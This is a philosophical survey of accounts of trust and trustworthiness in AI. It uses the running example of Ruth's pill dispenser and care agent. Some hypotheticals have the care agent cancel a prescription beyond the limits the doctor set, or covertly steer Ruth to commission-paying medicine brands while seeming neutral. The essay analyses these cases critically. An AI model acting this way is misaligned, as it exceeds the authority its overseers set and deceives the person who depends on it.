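Kelp and Simion let every function count, so a recommender that is as good as possible at keeping people watching is maximally trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching. It is not trustworthy when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories or doing what is morally right, because neither is its function. They don't think the harm it does makes it a less trustworthy recommender, just as a gang member who swiftly carries out the killings his boss orders is still a trustworthy gang member.

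Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, makes two objections to the obligation account. One concerns supererogation, doing more good than duty requires. Suppose device A has an obligation to navigate vehicles, and device B navigates them without any obligation but is just as strongly disposed to do so. Choi thinks B is at least as trustworthy at navigating as A, and perhaps more so, but on the obligation account B's disposition does not count toward its trustworthiness.

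Kelp and Simion reply that, on the most common view of supererogation, supererogatory acts are obligatory after all, though it may make no sense to enforce the obligation. Where there is no obligation, they see no difference in trustworthiness. If two nurseries have identical records but one gives the children a sticker every week, parents may prefer that one without thinking it more trustworthy. If it serves more fruit instead, it may well be more trustworthy, but only because moral and social norms already require nurseries to feed children well. This does not quite meet the objection, because Choi's devices, unlike the nurseries, have different obligations from each other. A moral obligation to do more good would not help device B either, because on this account a machine's obligations come only from its functions.

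Choi's other objection is that functions do not create obligations at all. He imagines that a bioengineer creates a woman whose mind is set on spending her life navigating vehicles, and that she survives thanks to this skill. She has no obligation to navigate, so he asks why a satellite navigation system would have one. He considers several answers the authors might give. If the system had a positive attitude towards navigating well, navigating well would be rational for it, but not obligatory. One of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics requires robots to protect their own existence, which a navigation system might do by navigating well, but that law would itself need a justification. The authors can hardly say that a machine becomes virtuous by exercising its function, since they reject virtue-based accounts as too human.

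Kelp and Simion answer that a function does not oblige a thing to fulfil it in all circumstances. A navigation system that nobody installs breaches no obligation because it is not in normal conditions, and one in a car that nobody drives breaches none because it is not functioning. This clarifies the obligation but doesn't explain why it exists. The engineered woman could be in perfect health, at the wheel of a working car, and still be free to take up gardening. Carter is more sympathetic to Kelp and Simion here. He thinks a critic would have to deny either that AI can have etiological functions or that such functions create norms, and that neither denial would be easy to defend.

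Rune Nyrup shares Carter's worry about systems that work properly but cause harm, and looks for a different source of obligations. As Kelp and Simion present his view, AI systems play human-like roles in social practices, and their obligations come from the norms that should govern those practices. These are roughly the norms that would best help a practice achieve its social function. Ruth's care agent might then owe her an explanation when it moves a dose, as a human carer would.

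Kelp and Simion doubt that this solves the problem. If the social function of recommending videos is to offer people things they will watch, the recommender could serve it perfectly and still spread conspiracy theories. Nyrup suggests defining social practices so that they must benefit everyone or let people hold each other to account, but recommending videos on YouTube might then not be a social practice. Kelp and Simion also find it implausible that moral norms apply to the machines that replaced factory workers, even though these machines also play human-like roles. In their view, moral norms govern how people use and modify AI, but have no bearing on how trustworthy it is. The factory example is weaker than they suggest, because a worker has a duty not to injure people nearby, and it doesn't seem absurd to call a robot untrustworthy if it keeps swinging its arm at them.

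Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, defends the requirement of goodwill against the function-based account. She argues that today's AI can at most be reliable, but that a network of the technology, its designers, the companies and the relevant social and legal institutions can be trustworthy. The technology in this network must be reliable, and the other agents must be trustworthy. She also argues that the function-based account wrongly implies that AI can betray people.

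Kelp and Simion are not convinced that this implication is wrong. They think a normative expectation separates betrayal from mere disappointment. If so, AI can betray people, because norms apply to it and people may hold it to those norms. They add that people ordinarily say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one. In their view, anyone who denies that machines can be trusted must explain why so many people are mistaken. They also object that one of Song's networks could be systematically racist or sexist even if everyone in it had goodwill and every device was reliable.

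They also argue that a theory should allow for trustworthy AI because patients may otherwise refuse to use excellent diagnostic systems. That is a reason to want patients to trust the systems, but it does not show that the systems are trustworthy in any sense beyond reliability.

### A system built to exploit its user

Suppose the company behind the care agent earns a commission on certain brands of medicine, and designs the agent to steer Ruth towards them while seeming to give neutral advice. If the agent does this very well, is it trustworthy?

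Simion and Kelp's best answer is the same one that covers the locked dispenser. The agent's design function is to sell, but if care agents persist because they help patients, the etiological norm takes precedence and the agent breaches it. But care agents may persist because of the commissions, in which case steering patients is part of their etiological function and the agent meets its obligations.

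The authors' definition of an etiological function requires that an AI system bring some benefit, but leaves open who must receive it. They could insist that only benefits to users count, but then the YouTube recommender might not have the etiological function of keeping people watching, since much of the benefit goes to the company. In replying to Carter, they accept that it has this function.

They could also say that the agent is trustworthy as a seller but not as an adviser. This distinction seems sensible, but it leaves out who can trust the agent. In their own example, the gang member's boss can trust him to carry out the killings, while his victims would be foolish to trust him with anything. The company is in the boss's position. Ruth is closer to the victims', and when she asks whether the agent is trustworthy, she wants to know whether she can trust it.

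The account partly allows for this, because the interests of the people talking help to determine which tasks count. For Ruth, those tasks include giving honest advice. But if neither the agent's design nor its history gives it the function of advising honestly, it has no obligation to do so, and as an adviser it is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. That is an odd conclusion about a machine that is cheating her. On this account, we can still condemn the company for using the agent this way, but only the company would be at fault.

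### Whether this is more than reliability

The account does not reduce trustworthiness to reliability in the weak sense of predictability. A cancer detector that misses every simple tumour is perfectly predictable, but Simion and Kelp can call it untrustworthy, even if it meets its makers' specification.

Engineers use "reliability" in a stronger sense, commonly defining it as the probability that an item will perform a required function under given conditions for a stated time. Apart from the stated time, this is almost the same as the measure of trustworthiness above when the obligation is to perform a function. The main difference is that engineers usually take the required function from a specification, whereas Simion and Kelp may take it from the history of that type of item. A sceptic such as Ryan could therefore accept Simion and Kelp's verdicts on dispensers and cancer detectors,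 but say "reliable at what such things are for" instead of "trustworthy".

They can resist this only if functional norms are obligations in the sense that matters for trust. Their example of the heart makes that hard to believe. A heart ought to pump blood in the same sense that a dispenser ought to release pills. If that sense were enough for trust, a healthy heart would count as trustworthy, and a man whose heart failed would be entitled to feel betrayed by it. Some people talk about their bodies this way, but few mean it literally.

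When people trust each other, the obligation is usually owed to someone, who can waive it or complain if it is broken. But some obligations are not owed to anyone in this way. Choi suggests that the rich may have a duty to give to the poor even if the poor have no right to the money, and he thinks the poor could not then properly feel betrayed if the rich gave nothing. Functional obligations seem to be at most of this second kind, since nothing in a dispenser's function makes it owe Ruth the pill.

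The account therefore reduces trustworthiness to competence at a function, though not to mere predictability. That competence may be all anyone needs from a pill dispenser. For assessing one, the account is also a better guide than a list of virtues, because an assessor using it would find out what dispensers are for and how often this one does it in normal conditions. But the account does not show that Ruth can properly hold the dispenser to any obligation.

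## Accounts that extend trust to things without minds

Simion and Kelp look for obligations that machines themselves have. Other philosophers change the concept of trust instead. Some widen it to cover things without minds, and others propose a separate notion for AI.

One case shows how much these proposals differ. Suppose the maker of Ruth's pill dispenser found in testing that a plastic gear swells in damp weather and sometimes jams, but sold the device without telling anyone. One wet morning the gear jams, and Ruth misses her heart pill. A sceptic such as Ryan would call the maker untrustworthy and the dispenser merely unreliable. On Simion and Kelp's account, the dispenser is untrustworthy too, because it failed to perform its function.

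### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that to trust something is to rely on it without questioning whether it is reliable. When he crosses a muddy field full of gopher holes, he relies on the ground but does not trust it, because he examines it before each step. He does trust a pavement, which he walks on while thinking about other things.

On Nguyen's account, someone who trusts X to do P is disposed to accept immediately that X will do P and to deflect questions about that acceptance. Nguyen adapts this structure from Holton's work on willpower, in which a resolution is an intention to do something plus a second intention not to let the first be deflected. Trust can give way, but only to stronger evidence than would normally count against the belief. Someone who distrusts a thing is disposed to keep questioning it, and someone disposed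 neither to question it nor to deflect questions about it is neutral.

People need this attitude because they cannot check everything. Beginning climbers often know that modern ropes don't break in ordinary use, but still worry about theirs halfway up a wall. The climbing teacher Arno Ilgner has them jump repeatedly from just above their last anchor until they are bored, then climb a little higher and do it again. They had good evidence about the rope from the start, but after the jumps they can stop thinking about it. Similarly, Nguyen lets Google's ordering of search results direct his attention almost as if it were part of his own thinking. He considers this one form of trust, alongside those that involve ascribing goodwill or a commitment to someone.

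This explains what trusting is, but not what makes a thing trustworthy. His example of an old climbing rope comes closest to explaining that. A climber deciding whether to trust the rope needs to know how people have used and abused it, not whether its manufacturer meant well. That suggests that a thing is trustworthy if people can safely stop checking it, which is not quite the same as being reliable. Two dispensers that each jam once a year are equally reliable, but if only one has an alarm that sounds when it jams, it is much safer to stop checking that one.

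On this reading, Ruth's dispenser was untrustworthy whatever its maker knew. The company's concealment still matters, because it kept her trusting a device she should have checked. If she had known about the gear, she would have looked in the tray on damp mornings.

### Betrayal by a rope

Nguyen accepts Baier's idea that a readiness to feel betrayed is a sign of trust, so he has to explain how a rope could betray anyone. He starts with people's own bodies and minds. Someone whose memory begins to fail feels something sharper than disappointment, although a memory cannot make promises or bear goodwill. Nguyen argues that we treat our memory as part of ourselves and feel alienated from it when it stops working with the rest of us. When we trust an outside thing, we bring it into our thinking and acting in much the same way. He calls the attitude behind this the integrative stance, in contrast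 to Holton's participant stance.

Nguyen's account explains some differences in how we react to failures that other accounts miss. He would be deeply annoyed if a shelf collapsed under his books, but he would react much more sharply if his car's steering suddenly failed. If the people who make Apple's laptops broke their commitments, he might be furious without feeling betrayed, because he was never working closely with them.

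However, Nguyen is explaining a feeling. He does not claim that objects are open to moral criticism, and his account does not entitle a climber to say that the rope owed her anything. On the wet morning, Ruth may feel that part of her daily routine has turned against her, but when she later learns about the tests, she will feel wronged by the company. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg holds that the betrayal people feel when a designed object fails is really directed at its makers. Nguyen answers that nobody designed the ground, and that the makers of some machine-learning systems neither understand nor control them. These are good replies for the ground and perhaps for a search engine, but the dispenser's maker understood the gear perfectly well, so Goldberg seems to be right in Ruth's case.

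### Ordinary usage and the charge of changing the subject

A natural objection is that Nguyen's account does not describe trust. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, points out that if unquestioning reliance is enough, Kant's neighbours trusted him as soon as they stopped wondering whether he would take his walk. Baier used the example to show that they relied on him without trusting him. Nguyen's account would also exclude people who seem to trust someone while monitoring them.

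Defenders of the wider concept reply that people already talk this way. They trust Google Maps to find the fastest route, and don't trust a robot vacuum cleaner to clean the flat properly. Nguyen collects examples from writers with no stake in the philosophical dispute. A manual on trail running tells runners not to trust wooden bridges and stiles, or the churned-up ground beside them. Runners often have to step there anyway, so the advice is to rely on these things carefully. Betty Berzon, who lived through a major earthquake, wrote about "being betrayed by the ground underneath you". People rely on the ground as much after an earthquake as before it, so they must have lost something other than reliance.

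Talk of trusting objects may be metaphorical. Viehoff gives the example "My laptop loves to crash while I teach", from which nobody concludes that laptops can love. Nguyen says that even if "trust" is a metaphor here, there must be a reason why people choose it. That is true, but finding the reason would not make the metaphor literal. Ordinary speech is also a poor guide to the difference between trust and reliance. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) observe in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* that it makes equal sense to say that I trust my scale and that I rely on my cardiologist. Usage shows that Nguyen did not invent the idea of trusting objects, but it can't show that trusting a rope and trusting a friend are the same kind of thing, or that a rope can be trustworthy in the sense that sceptics deny.

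### What the concept is for

Viehoff thinks appeals to usage and intuition will not settle the matter. He treats it as a problem of conceptual engineering, which asks what concept it would be best to have, not only what concept people have now. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto because that definition fitted their theories better.

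Comparing concepts of trust requires knowing what they are for. Viehoff identifies four requirements that philosophers on both sides widely accept. A concept of trust should distinguish trust from reliance, explain how trust can be rational and support cooperation, make sense of people's feelings when trust fails, and leave room for distrust as more than the absence of trust. He thinks a proposal that meets most of these is still about trust, though one that ignored the feelings altogether would change the subject.

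He then asks whether a concept that does not require agency could do this work:

- **Reliance.** A concept limited to agents picks out those whom we can motivate by trusting them. The wider concept picks out what we can stop checking. Both distinctions help people decide what to depend on.
- **Cooperation.** People who know that others are counting on them may come through for that reason. But cooperation also needs people who stop monitoring each other and settle on a course of action.
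- **Feelings.** Even between people, "betrayal" is often too strong a word. When a student misses an online appointment, Viehoff is slightly annoyed, while a violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels something much worse. He concludes that the essential element is surprise at the sudden reversal of a reasonable expectation.
- **Distrust.** On the wider concept, someone who distrusts a thing keeps monitoring it, even if she has to use it.

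Viehoff finds no concept of trust clearly better, provided that everyone knows which one they are using. The weakest step is the one about feelings, because Stan the burglar, who relies on Jane being out but doesn't trust her, would also reasonably be surprised if she came home at noon. If surprise is all that remains of betrayal, only the unquestioning attitude distinguishes trust from reliance.

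People do not always know which concept they are using. Viehoff borrows an example from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, in which a school's staff would define "parent" as a biological parent but in practice use the word for whoever mainly looks after the child. Sceptics who worry about responsibility assume a similar mismatch, in which people call a system trustworthy in the thin sense but still treat it as an agent. Viehoff replies that people could learn the thin definition. He also cites research by Malle and Ullman in which people who thought AI could be assessed for trustworthiness were no more likely to give it full moral responsibility.

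His main argument for the wider concept is that it makes room for distrust. If machines are not the kind of thing anyone can trust, nobody can distrust them either, and people can only decide whether to rely on them. That choice is little help to people who have to use technology they don't understand, made by companies whose aims may differ from theirs. Open distrust might also push designers to do better. When news of the faulty gear gets out, Ruth may have no other dispenser to use, but she can still distrust this one and check it every morning.

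But Viehoff also wants to allow for anger and resentment towards the technology, and Ruth already has a better target for those. He admits that resentment can be useful without being fitting, and that it is hard to predict how changing the concept would affect people.

Viehoff does not settle on one account of what makes a thing trustworthy, but he leans towards Philip Nickel's. On this view, people trust a thing when they give it discretion over something they value, predict that it will serve its purpose, and hold that it ought to. It would be trustworthy if it used that discretion as it should. If it fails, its designer is to blame. On this account, Ruth's dispenser fell short of what she expected of it, and the company is to blame. But the dispenser has hardly any discretion, so the account fits the care agent better. Viehoff also acknowledges that if betrayal is directed at the designer,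 a sceptic will say that the trust should be too.

### A separate notion for AI

Zanotti and colleagues prefer separate notions of trust for AI and for persons to one wide notion. They argue that trustworthy AI should combine reliability with ethical features. Their main example is software that detects skin cancer. In tests, such systems match or outperform doctors, but some do significantly worse on dark skin, and often no one can reconstruct how they reached a diagnosis. On this proposal, a trustworthy system is reliable, fair, reasonably transparent and respectful of people's autonomy, and humans oversee its use. It does not need goodwill or obligations, which they reserve for trust between persons.

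Both notions require reliability and something ethical beyond it, and both offer some assurance to people who are vulnerable and at risk. In one example, a colleague called Jessie holds a rickety ladder. Jessie's obligation not to let go on purpose gives the climber an assurance that a record of holding ladders steady would not. The ethical constraints on an AI system are supposed to give a patient or a defendant the same kind of assurance.

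The core contains less than this suggests. Jessie can recognise the obligation and act on it, whereas other people have to make the software fair. And a detector that often misses cancers on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin. Here too, a sceptic could accept the whole list and ask only for AI that is "reliable and ethically acceptable". Zanotti and colleagues answer that reliance cannot capture vulnerability and risk, but someone who crosses an unsound bridge is vulnerable and at risk while only relying on it. They also worry that building ethics into reliability would encourage people to treat moral problems as technical ones, but building ethics into trustworthiness could do the same.

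Zanotti and colleagues do not want further notions for lifts and thermostats, whose behaviour is more likely to follow from specific instructions or components. The pill dispenser belongs with these, so in Ruth's case only the company was untrustworthy. The care agent is different. Zanotti and colleagues build on the European guidelines, which require open communication about what a system can do. If the agent's maker hid a known fault, the agent itself would be less trustworthy, and an honest announcement could make it more trustworthy even if its code stayed the same. That sounds odd for a property of software, but less so if trustworthiness also covers how people present and use the software.

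In *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, Donati (2024) thinks this approach is heading in the right direction. She places artificial agents on a spectrum between inanimate objects and people. Unlike a broken thermostat, which leaves the house cold, a driverless car may have to decide whom to hit. In her view, sceptics miss this moral dimension by treating the car like an inanimate object such as a shelf, and Simion and Kelp miss it by giving one account for everything. Trusting such an agent means expecting it to be technically competent and to make decisions that fit society's moral values and its users' expectations, so a trustworthy agent would meet both conditions.

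Much of Donati's argument appeals to how much harm a failure can do, but the amount of harm cannot determine whether a machine belongs in the middle of the spectrum. She concedes that a landmine can do terrible harm, but replies that, unlike an autonomous weapon, it does not assess a situation before it explodes. By that test, the dispenser belongs near the thermostat even though its failure could kill Ruth, and again only the company was untrustworthy. Donati offers her position as a sketch and does not say how much decision-making a machine must do before people can trust it rather than only rely on it.

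### The institution around the machine

Another approach changes what counts as the trustee. In a 2024 conference abstract, *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Sturm and Madock aim for an account that neither limits trustworthiness to full moral agents nor reduces it to reliability. They treat an AI system as a complex arrangement spread across an institution, and they consider only systems that help decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit or a harm. They consider such a system trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally relevant facts in that setting, and publicly provides evidence of both.

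The dispenser makes no decisions of this sort, and Purves and colleagues want to exclude mere tools. Their account would apply if Ruth's health insurer used a program to decide which patients get a visiting nurse. If the insurer knew that the program underrated the needs of people who live alone and didn't disclose it, the program and the insurer together would be untrustworthy, partly because the insurer hid the problem.

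The requirement to respond to moral facts should keep this account from reducing trustworthiness to reliability. But if the insurer's staff are the ones who respond to those facts, the system meets the requirement because it includes people, much like the networks that Song describes, and someone who doubts that machines can be trustworthy could accept the whole account.

The requirement of public evidence is also questionable, since a new pharmacist can be honest and careful before she can prove it. The requirement is more plausible for institutions, because patients cannot challenge an insurer's decisions if it keeps its records secret, even if every decision is correct.

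## Normative expectations of machines: the Buechner–Tavani model

Some philosophers keep the demanding notion of trust, on which the truster holds the trustee to doing something, and argue that people can trust machines in that sense too. Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani, who also devised the robot chauffeur example, did this in 2011 with a model that combines ideas from Strawson, Holton and Walker. *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust* (Buechner 2020) restates the model and adds conditions about trusting oneself. The model gives conditions under which A trusts B to do X, where A and B can each be a person or an artificial agent. It is therefore meant to cover Ruth's trust in her pharmacist, any trust she has in her care agent, and any trust the pharmacy's ordering agent has in the wholesaler's.

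### Two kinds of expectation

The model rests on Walker's idea of a normative expectation, which she puts as "I expect it of you". *Trust and Ecological Rationality in a Computing Context* (Buechner 2013) distinguishes this from a predictive expectation and argues that neither implies the other. Stan the burglar predicts Jane's movements but does not hold her to them. Ruth may hold her nephew to visiting on her birthday without having thought about whether he will come. If he forgets without a good excuse, she can fairly resent it.

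Learning someone's motive can affect both predictive and normative expectations. Suppose a neighbour offers to fetch Ruth's tablets because she knows that Ruth can't walk that far. Learning this gives Ruth more reason to predict that the neighbour will go. In Buechner's view, it also gives Ruth a claim on the neighbour to do what she said she would.

### The five conditions

On the model, A trusts B to do X when:

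1. A has a normative expectation that B will do X.
2. B is responsible for doing X.
3. A is disposed to expect B to do X responsibly.
4. A's expectation can turn out to be mistaken.
5. Once the first four conditions hold, A develops a disposition to trust B.

The first condition excludes Stan. Buechner also excludes cases where coercion produced the normative expectation itself, though he allows that someone who was coerced into expecting another person to do something may also trust that person to do it.

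The second condition requires that B be responsible for X, whatever A believes. Responsibility commits B to doing X, and without that commitment A would have little to hold B to.

The third condition requires A to see B as responsible. If a hospital porter is responsible for moving Ruth's wheelchair but she takes him for a helpful visitor, she does not trust him in this sense, however well he moves it. The word "responsibly" also covers more than X itself. Things can go wrong in ways A cannot list beforehand, and solving one problem may cause another. A therefore expects B to watch for such problems and deal with them. Buechner limits this to problems within B's abilities, because it would be absurd to hold anyone responsible for more.

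The fourth condition allows for misplaced trust. The fifth turns the expectation into a standing attitude, so A does not have to keep checking that the other conditions still hold. Buechner thinks saving this effort is essential to trust, a view close to Nguyen's. But Nguyen's climber only has to stop questioning the rope, whereas a truster on this model must also hold the trustee to a normative expectation. Since the fifth condition uses the word "trust", the list can't explain trust to someone who has no idea what it is, and most of the explanation it does give comes from the first three conditions.

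### Strangers on a subway platform

Buechner and Tavani considered Holton's account, on which trust is reliance from within the participant stance, and found it hard to extend to machines. A passage from Holton, quoted in Nickel's *Trust in Technological Systems* (2011), suggests why. In it, Holton uses a machine as his example of something that can disappoint us but not make us feel betrayed. If trusting something means being ready to resent and thank it as one would a person, the account seems to exclude machines.

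Walker's idea of default trust looks more promising because it doesn't require the truster to know the trustee. A zone of default trust is a setting in which people know what is normal and what they can expect of whom. On a crowded subway platform, for example, passengers leave each other enough room that nobody is in danger of falling. They are strangers, or what Buechner calls generic individuals, yet each passenger expects room of the others and knows that they expect the same of her. If a man shoves his way along the edge, even people who hadn't been thinking about him will resent it.

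On Buechner's account, a woman who walks down a street without thinking about how others could harm her shows default trust only if she doesn't think about it because she trusts them not to. Default trust requires more than an absence of worry, so it would not be trust if she were just absorbed in a phone call.

The passengers need no opinion about the man's character or feelings. They expect him to give them room because he is another passenger. A machine can also have a role in a familiar setting. Buechner's example is an online financial transaction, which requires artificial agents. Someone who pays a bill online may not know whether a clerk or a program handles it, and may expect the same of either. Buechner claims that in such zones artificial agents can be responsible for doing what people and other artificial agents expect of them, and can have normative expectations of their own.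 Trust can also become diffuse, so that a customer trusts the bank without trusting anyone in particular there.

Lloyd Carr, in *Trust – distinguishing forms, kinds, and degrees*, doubts that trust can be both a default and a normative expectation. Default trust happens to people who feel at ease somewhere, and he thinks a normative expectation cannot arise without thought. He also argues that a default needs no justification, so anyone who gives reasons for default trust no longer treats it as a default. Neither objection is convincing. The passengers never decided to expect room of each other, but their resentment shows that they expected it. Courts have good reasons to presume innocence, and the presumption is still a default.

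The first of these objections is harder to answer for machines. Resentment on the platform shows that people had an expectation without noticing it. But when a payment program fails, the customer's anger may only be frustration with a tool, or resentment towards the bank.

### The dispenser and the care agent under the model

Only the second condition is purely about the trustee, so whether Ruth's machines pass the others depends largely on Ruth.

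The pill dispenser seems to fail the first condition, because Ruth predicts that it will release a tablet at eight but it would be odd for her to hold it to doing so. It fails the second because it only carries out rules that its maker wrote, and the maker answers for them. It fails the third because there is no difference between its dispensing responsibly and its just dispensing. It can't detect that the pharmacist has loaded the wrong tablets. It easily meets the fourth, since it can jam. Ruth may have stopped looking in the tray, which resembles the fifth condition, but this disposition has to follow from the other four, and hers is a habit of reliance.

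The care agent does better on the first condition and plausibly passes it, because it is natural to expect things of the agent. Ruth's doctor has told it what it may change, and it can state those limits when asked. If it cancels the useless tablet, Ruth can tell it that it should have asked first, and it can give a relevant reply.

It also meets the third condition, because reordering a medicine responsibly involves more than placing an order. If the pharmacy is about to close for a week, a responsible agent would order early or find another pharmacy, and would warn the doctor if neither worked. The cancelled tablet shows that Ruth's expectation can be mistaken, which satisfies the fourth condition. If she leaves her orders to the agent without thinking about them, she has the disposition described in the fifth. But unless the agent is responsible for keeping to the doctor's limits, the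 second condition fails, and she doesn't trust the agent in Buechner and Tavani's sense.

### Rising dough

Buechner discusses the objection that people cannot have normative expectations of machines, in which case even the care agent would fail the first condition. Bakers predict that dough will rise in the oven, but they do not think it is obliged to, and it would make no sense to resent it for staying flat. According to the objection, people can likewise predict that a program will transfer their money, but they cannot normatively expect it to.

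Buechner replies that in a zone of default trust, people can have normative expectations of generic others, including artificial agents, because trust spreads to the agents in the zone. He refers readers to earlier papers for more and leaves a detailed description of how trust spreads to machines to another paper.

As it stands, the reply does not show what is wrong with the comparison. A bakery is also a zone of default trust. Bakers who have just met expect each other not to leave knives at the bottom of a full sink, but they don't extend this trust to the dough, even though the bakery needs dough to function. Passengers on a platform expect one another to make room, but they expect only that the escalator will run. Being part of a zone is therefore not enough to make something an object of this trust, and Buechner has to say what a program has that dough lacks.

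He suggests that people can engage in trust with artificial agents as though the agents had selves, provided that the agents can reason competently about trust and have the concept of a self. He also wants an artificial agent to know some explicit account of trust, which he does not generally require of people. Otherwise, he argues, we would have no idea what the agent was doing, even if it behaved as such an account describes. The care agent may meet these requirements, while the dough and the dispenser do not. But meeting them would not show that the care agent is bound by anything, since it could explain debt to Ruth without owing anything itself.

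Nickel has a better reply, though it does not give Buechner all he needs. Someone who bets on heads has no grounds for anger at the coin when it lands on tails, but does if the coin fails to register in a vending machine, because coins are supposed to work there. Nickel argues that people feel entitled to such performance from their computers, their cars, and even their own memories. If they were only making predictions, a failure might puzzle them and lead them to revise their estimates, but would give them no reason to be angry at the object. Yet this entitlement is not a right, because it does not require anyone to have a duty to provide the performance.

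So the objection is wrong if it assumes that an expectation must be either a prediction or a demand on someone who could be blamed. When Ruth says that the dispenser was supposed to release her pill, she can mean more than that she thought it would. But Nickel holds that this entitlement does not by itself make blame or a sense of betrayal appropriate, whereas Buechner's normative expectations can justify resentment. "Supposed to" may also apply to dough, since a baker who used fresh yeast can say that a flat loaf was supposed to rise. Nickel shows that people can expect more of a dispenser than of a tossed coin, but not that they can hold it to an expectation in the way they hold a stranger on the platform to one.

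### Whether the machine is responsible

The second condition requires the trusted party to be responsible for what is expected of it, and sceptics such as Ryan deny that machines can be responsible. Carr thinks that people can trust machines and agrees with much of the model, but he too holds that a self-driving car or a surgical robot cannot take on obligations. Buechner claims that artificial agents in default zones can be responsible, but the five conditions do not explain where that responsibility would come from.

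A trustee's duty can't come from the truster's expectation alone. Carr points out that one person can trust another to commit a murder, and that a trustee may never know that she is being trusted.

Being able to do something isn't enough to make an agent responsible for it either. Buechner's limit on responsibility implies only that an agent isn't responsible for what it can't do. A passer-by could water Ruth's plants but isn't responsible for doing so. The care agent can check each order against the doctor's limits, so inability doesn't excuse it when it oversteps them. But that doesn't settle whether the agent itself is responsible or only the firm behind it.

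Nickel rejects the usual alternative, that people trust the makers rather than the machines. He argues that a driver who turns the key relies on the ignition to fire, and the manufacturer's employees do not fire it, so the driver must be trusting the car. He may be right about what the driver relies on, but the manufacturer can still be responsible if a badly made ignition fails.

Buechner could weaken the second condition so that the truster only has to regard the trustee as responsible. Then people could trust machines, but Ruth could meet the condition just by being confused about her dispenser. Ryan would call her trust misplaced, since he thinks people can trust AI but are always mistaken to do so. If Buechner keeps the original condition and the dispenser is not responsible, Ruth doesn't trust it, even if she feels that she does.

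### When the trustee deserves it

Because the model describes only when trust exists, even a machine that met all five conditions might not be trustworthy. A pharmacist who secretly dilutes his medicines meets them. His customers expect full-strength medicine from him, he is responsible for supplying it, and they expect him to do so responsibly. They are mistaken, as the fourth condition allows, and they have long since stopped wondering whether to trust him.

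We would have to add two conditions to say when B deserves the trust: A can properly expect X of B, and B is strongly disposed to do X and to deal responsibly with obstacles. The care agent that cancels the useless tablet does not meet these conditions, because Ruth and her doctor can properly expect it to leave the prescription alone. An agent that never oversteps its limits but does nothing when the pharmacy closes would not meet them either.

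Trust is supposed to spare the truster from working out everything that could go wrong. But Buechner points out that if she is justified in trusting only after checking how the trustee would notice and handle such problems, she has to do that work anyway. He leaves this difficulty to another paper, though other parts of his argument suggest an answer. He holds that any two people who trust each other also depend on countless others doing their part, and that several people are better at noticing trouble than one. Ruth could therefore leave the checking to people who can test the care agent, provided she has reason to trust them.

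Such checks are needed even when a person feels at ease with the agent. After a year of punctual deliveries, Ruth may feel comfortable with her care agent even if it has been steering her towards brands that pay its maker a commission. Carr doubts that trust is the default for most people, because many live with danger, prejudice or exploitation and have to stay wary. He gives no figures and grants that the question is largely empirical. But if he is right, feeling at ease may depend as much on a person's good fortune as on how well others behave.

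## Functional autonomy and the levels of artificial agent

Buechner and Tavani's model does not explain how a machine could be responsible for anything, so it has the same problem with both of Ruth's machines. Yet it would be strange to treat the two alike, since the dispenser only follows its schedule while the care agent makes choices. Engineers and philosophers often mark this difference by calling the care agent "autonomous", but they do not all mean the same thing by the word.

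### Automation, functional autonomy and moral autonomy

An agent has functional autonomy if it can choose and carry out actions without direct human intervention, regardless of its inner life. Tampere University's *What does it mean for AI systems to respect human autonomy?* attributes this kind of capacity to animals "from bees to buffaloes" and to some machines.

Running unsupervised is not enough to make a machine autonomous. The dispenser works all week without anyone touching it, but its maker foresaw everything it does. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, engineers see autonomy as the next step after automation, which largely meant anticipating every eventuality and writing it into the program. *Making Moral Machines*, by Formosa and Malcolm Ryan (not the Mark Ryan who argues that AI cannot be trusted), makes a similar distinction. A robot that follows one preprogrammed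 route is not autonomous, whereas a vehicle that can drive many routes and respond to what it meets on the way is. The care agent is like the vehicle because it can respond to situations nobody wrote a rule for, such as the week when Ruth visits her sister, forgets her tablets and needs a pharmacy in another town.

Moral autonomy is more demanding because it requires governing oneself by reasons one endorses. A nurse exercises it when she refuses to falsify a patient's chart because she thinks it would be wrong. The care agent might refuse the same request, but the refusal alone would not show that it endorsed the reasons for refusing. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, similarly reserves full autonomy for agents that can form a plan for their own lives and change it as they learn more.

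People easily confuse the two meanings of "autonomous". The philosopher John Kekes calls an action autonomous only if the agent chose it without being forced, understood its significance and judged it better than the alternatives. Floridi and Sanders (2001), in *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics*, object that this is closer to a definition of freedom. No animal or artificial agent could meet it, and many human beings couldn't either. When they call an agent autonomous, they mean that it regulates itself. Someone who hears an engineer call the care agent autonomous and concludes that it must answer for what it does has confused self-regulation with autonomy in Kekes's sense.

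Functional autonomy also comes in degrees. Wheeler treats it as control over one's own activity, and takes three measures of it from Margaret Boden. The first is how far the agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour. The second is how far those mechanisms emerged within the agent instead of coming from an outside designer. Wheeler illustrates this with Craig Reynolds's simulated birds, which fly around obstacles as a flock although each bird follows only three simple rules about its neighbours, none of which is about flocking. The third is how far the agent can reflect on its mechanisms and change them. The dispenser scores zero on all three. The care agent has some autonomy on the first measure if it learns from Ruth's habits, and on the third if its makers let it revise its own instructions.

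Wheeler, following Daniel Dennett, points out that others can still sometimes steer a self-controlling agent by controlling what it encounters, and that this doesn't undermine the agent's claim to autonomy. A drug company, for example, might steer the care agent by filling the web with praise for its tablets, even if nobody gave the agent an order.

### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders define an agent very broadly, as a system that is part of an environment and starts some change in it. They then sort agents by two distinctions:

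| | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | a person, an animal | a robot, a software virus |
| Heteronomous | a flood, an earthquake | traffic, inflation |

An autonomous agent has some control over its states and actions. It senses its surroundings, responds to changes in them, and pursues its goals without direct intervention from other agents. An agent that is not autonomous is heteronomous. Traffic depends on what drivers do but has no goal of its own. Ruth's supply network looks similar. The courier's agent and the wholesaler's agent each pursue a goal, but nothing in the network had the four-day delay as its goal.

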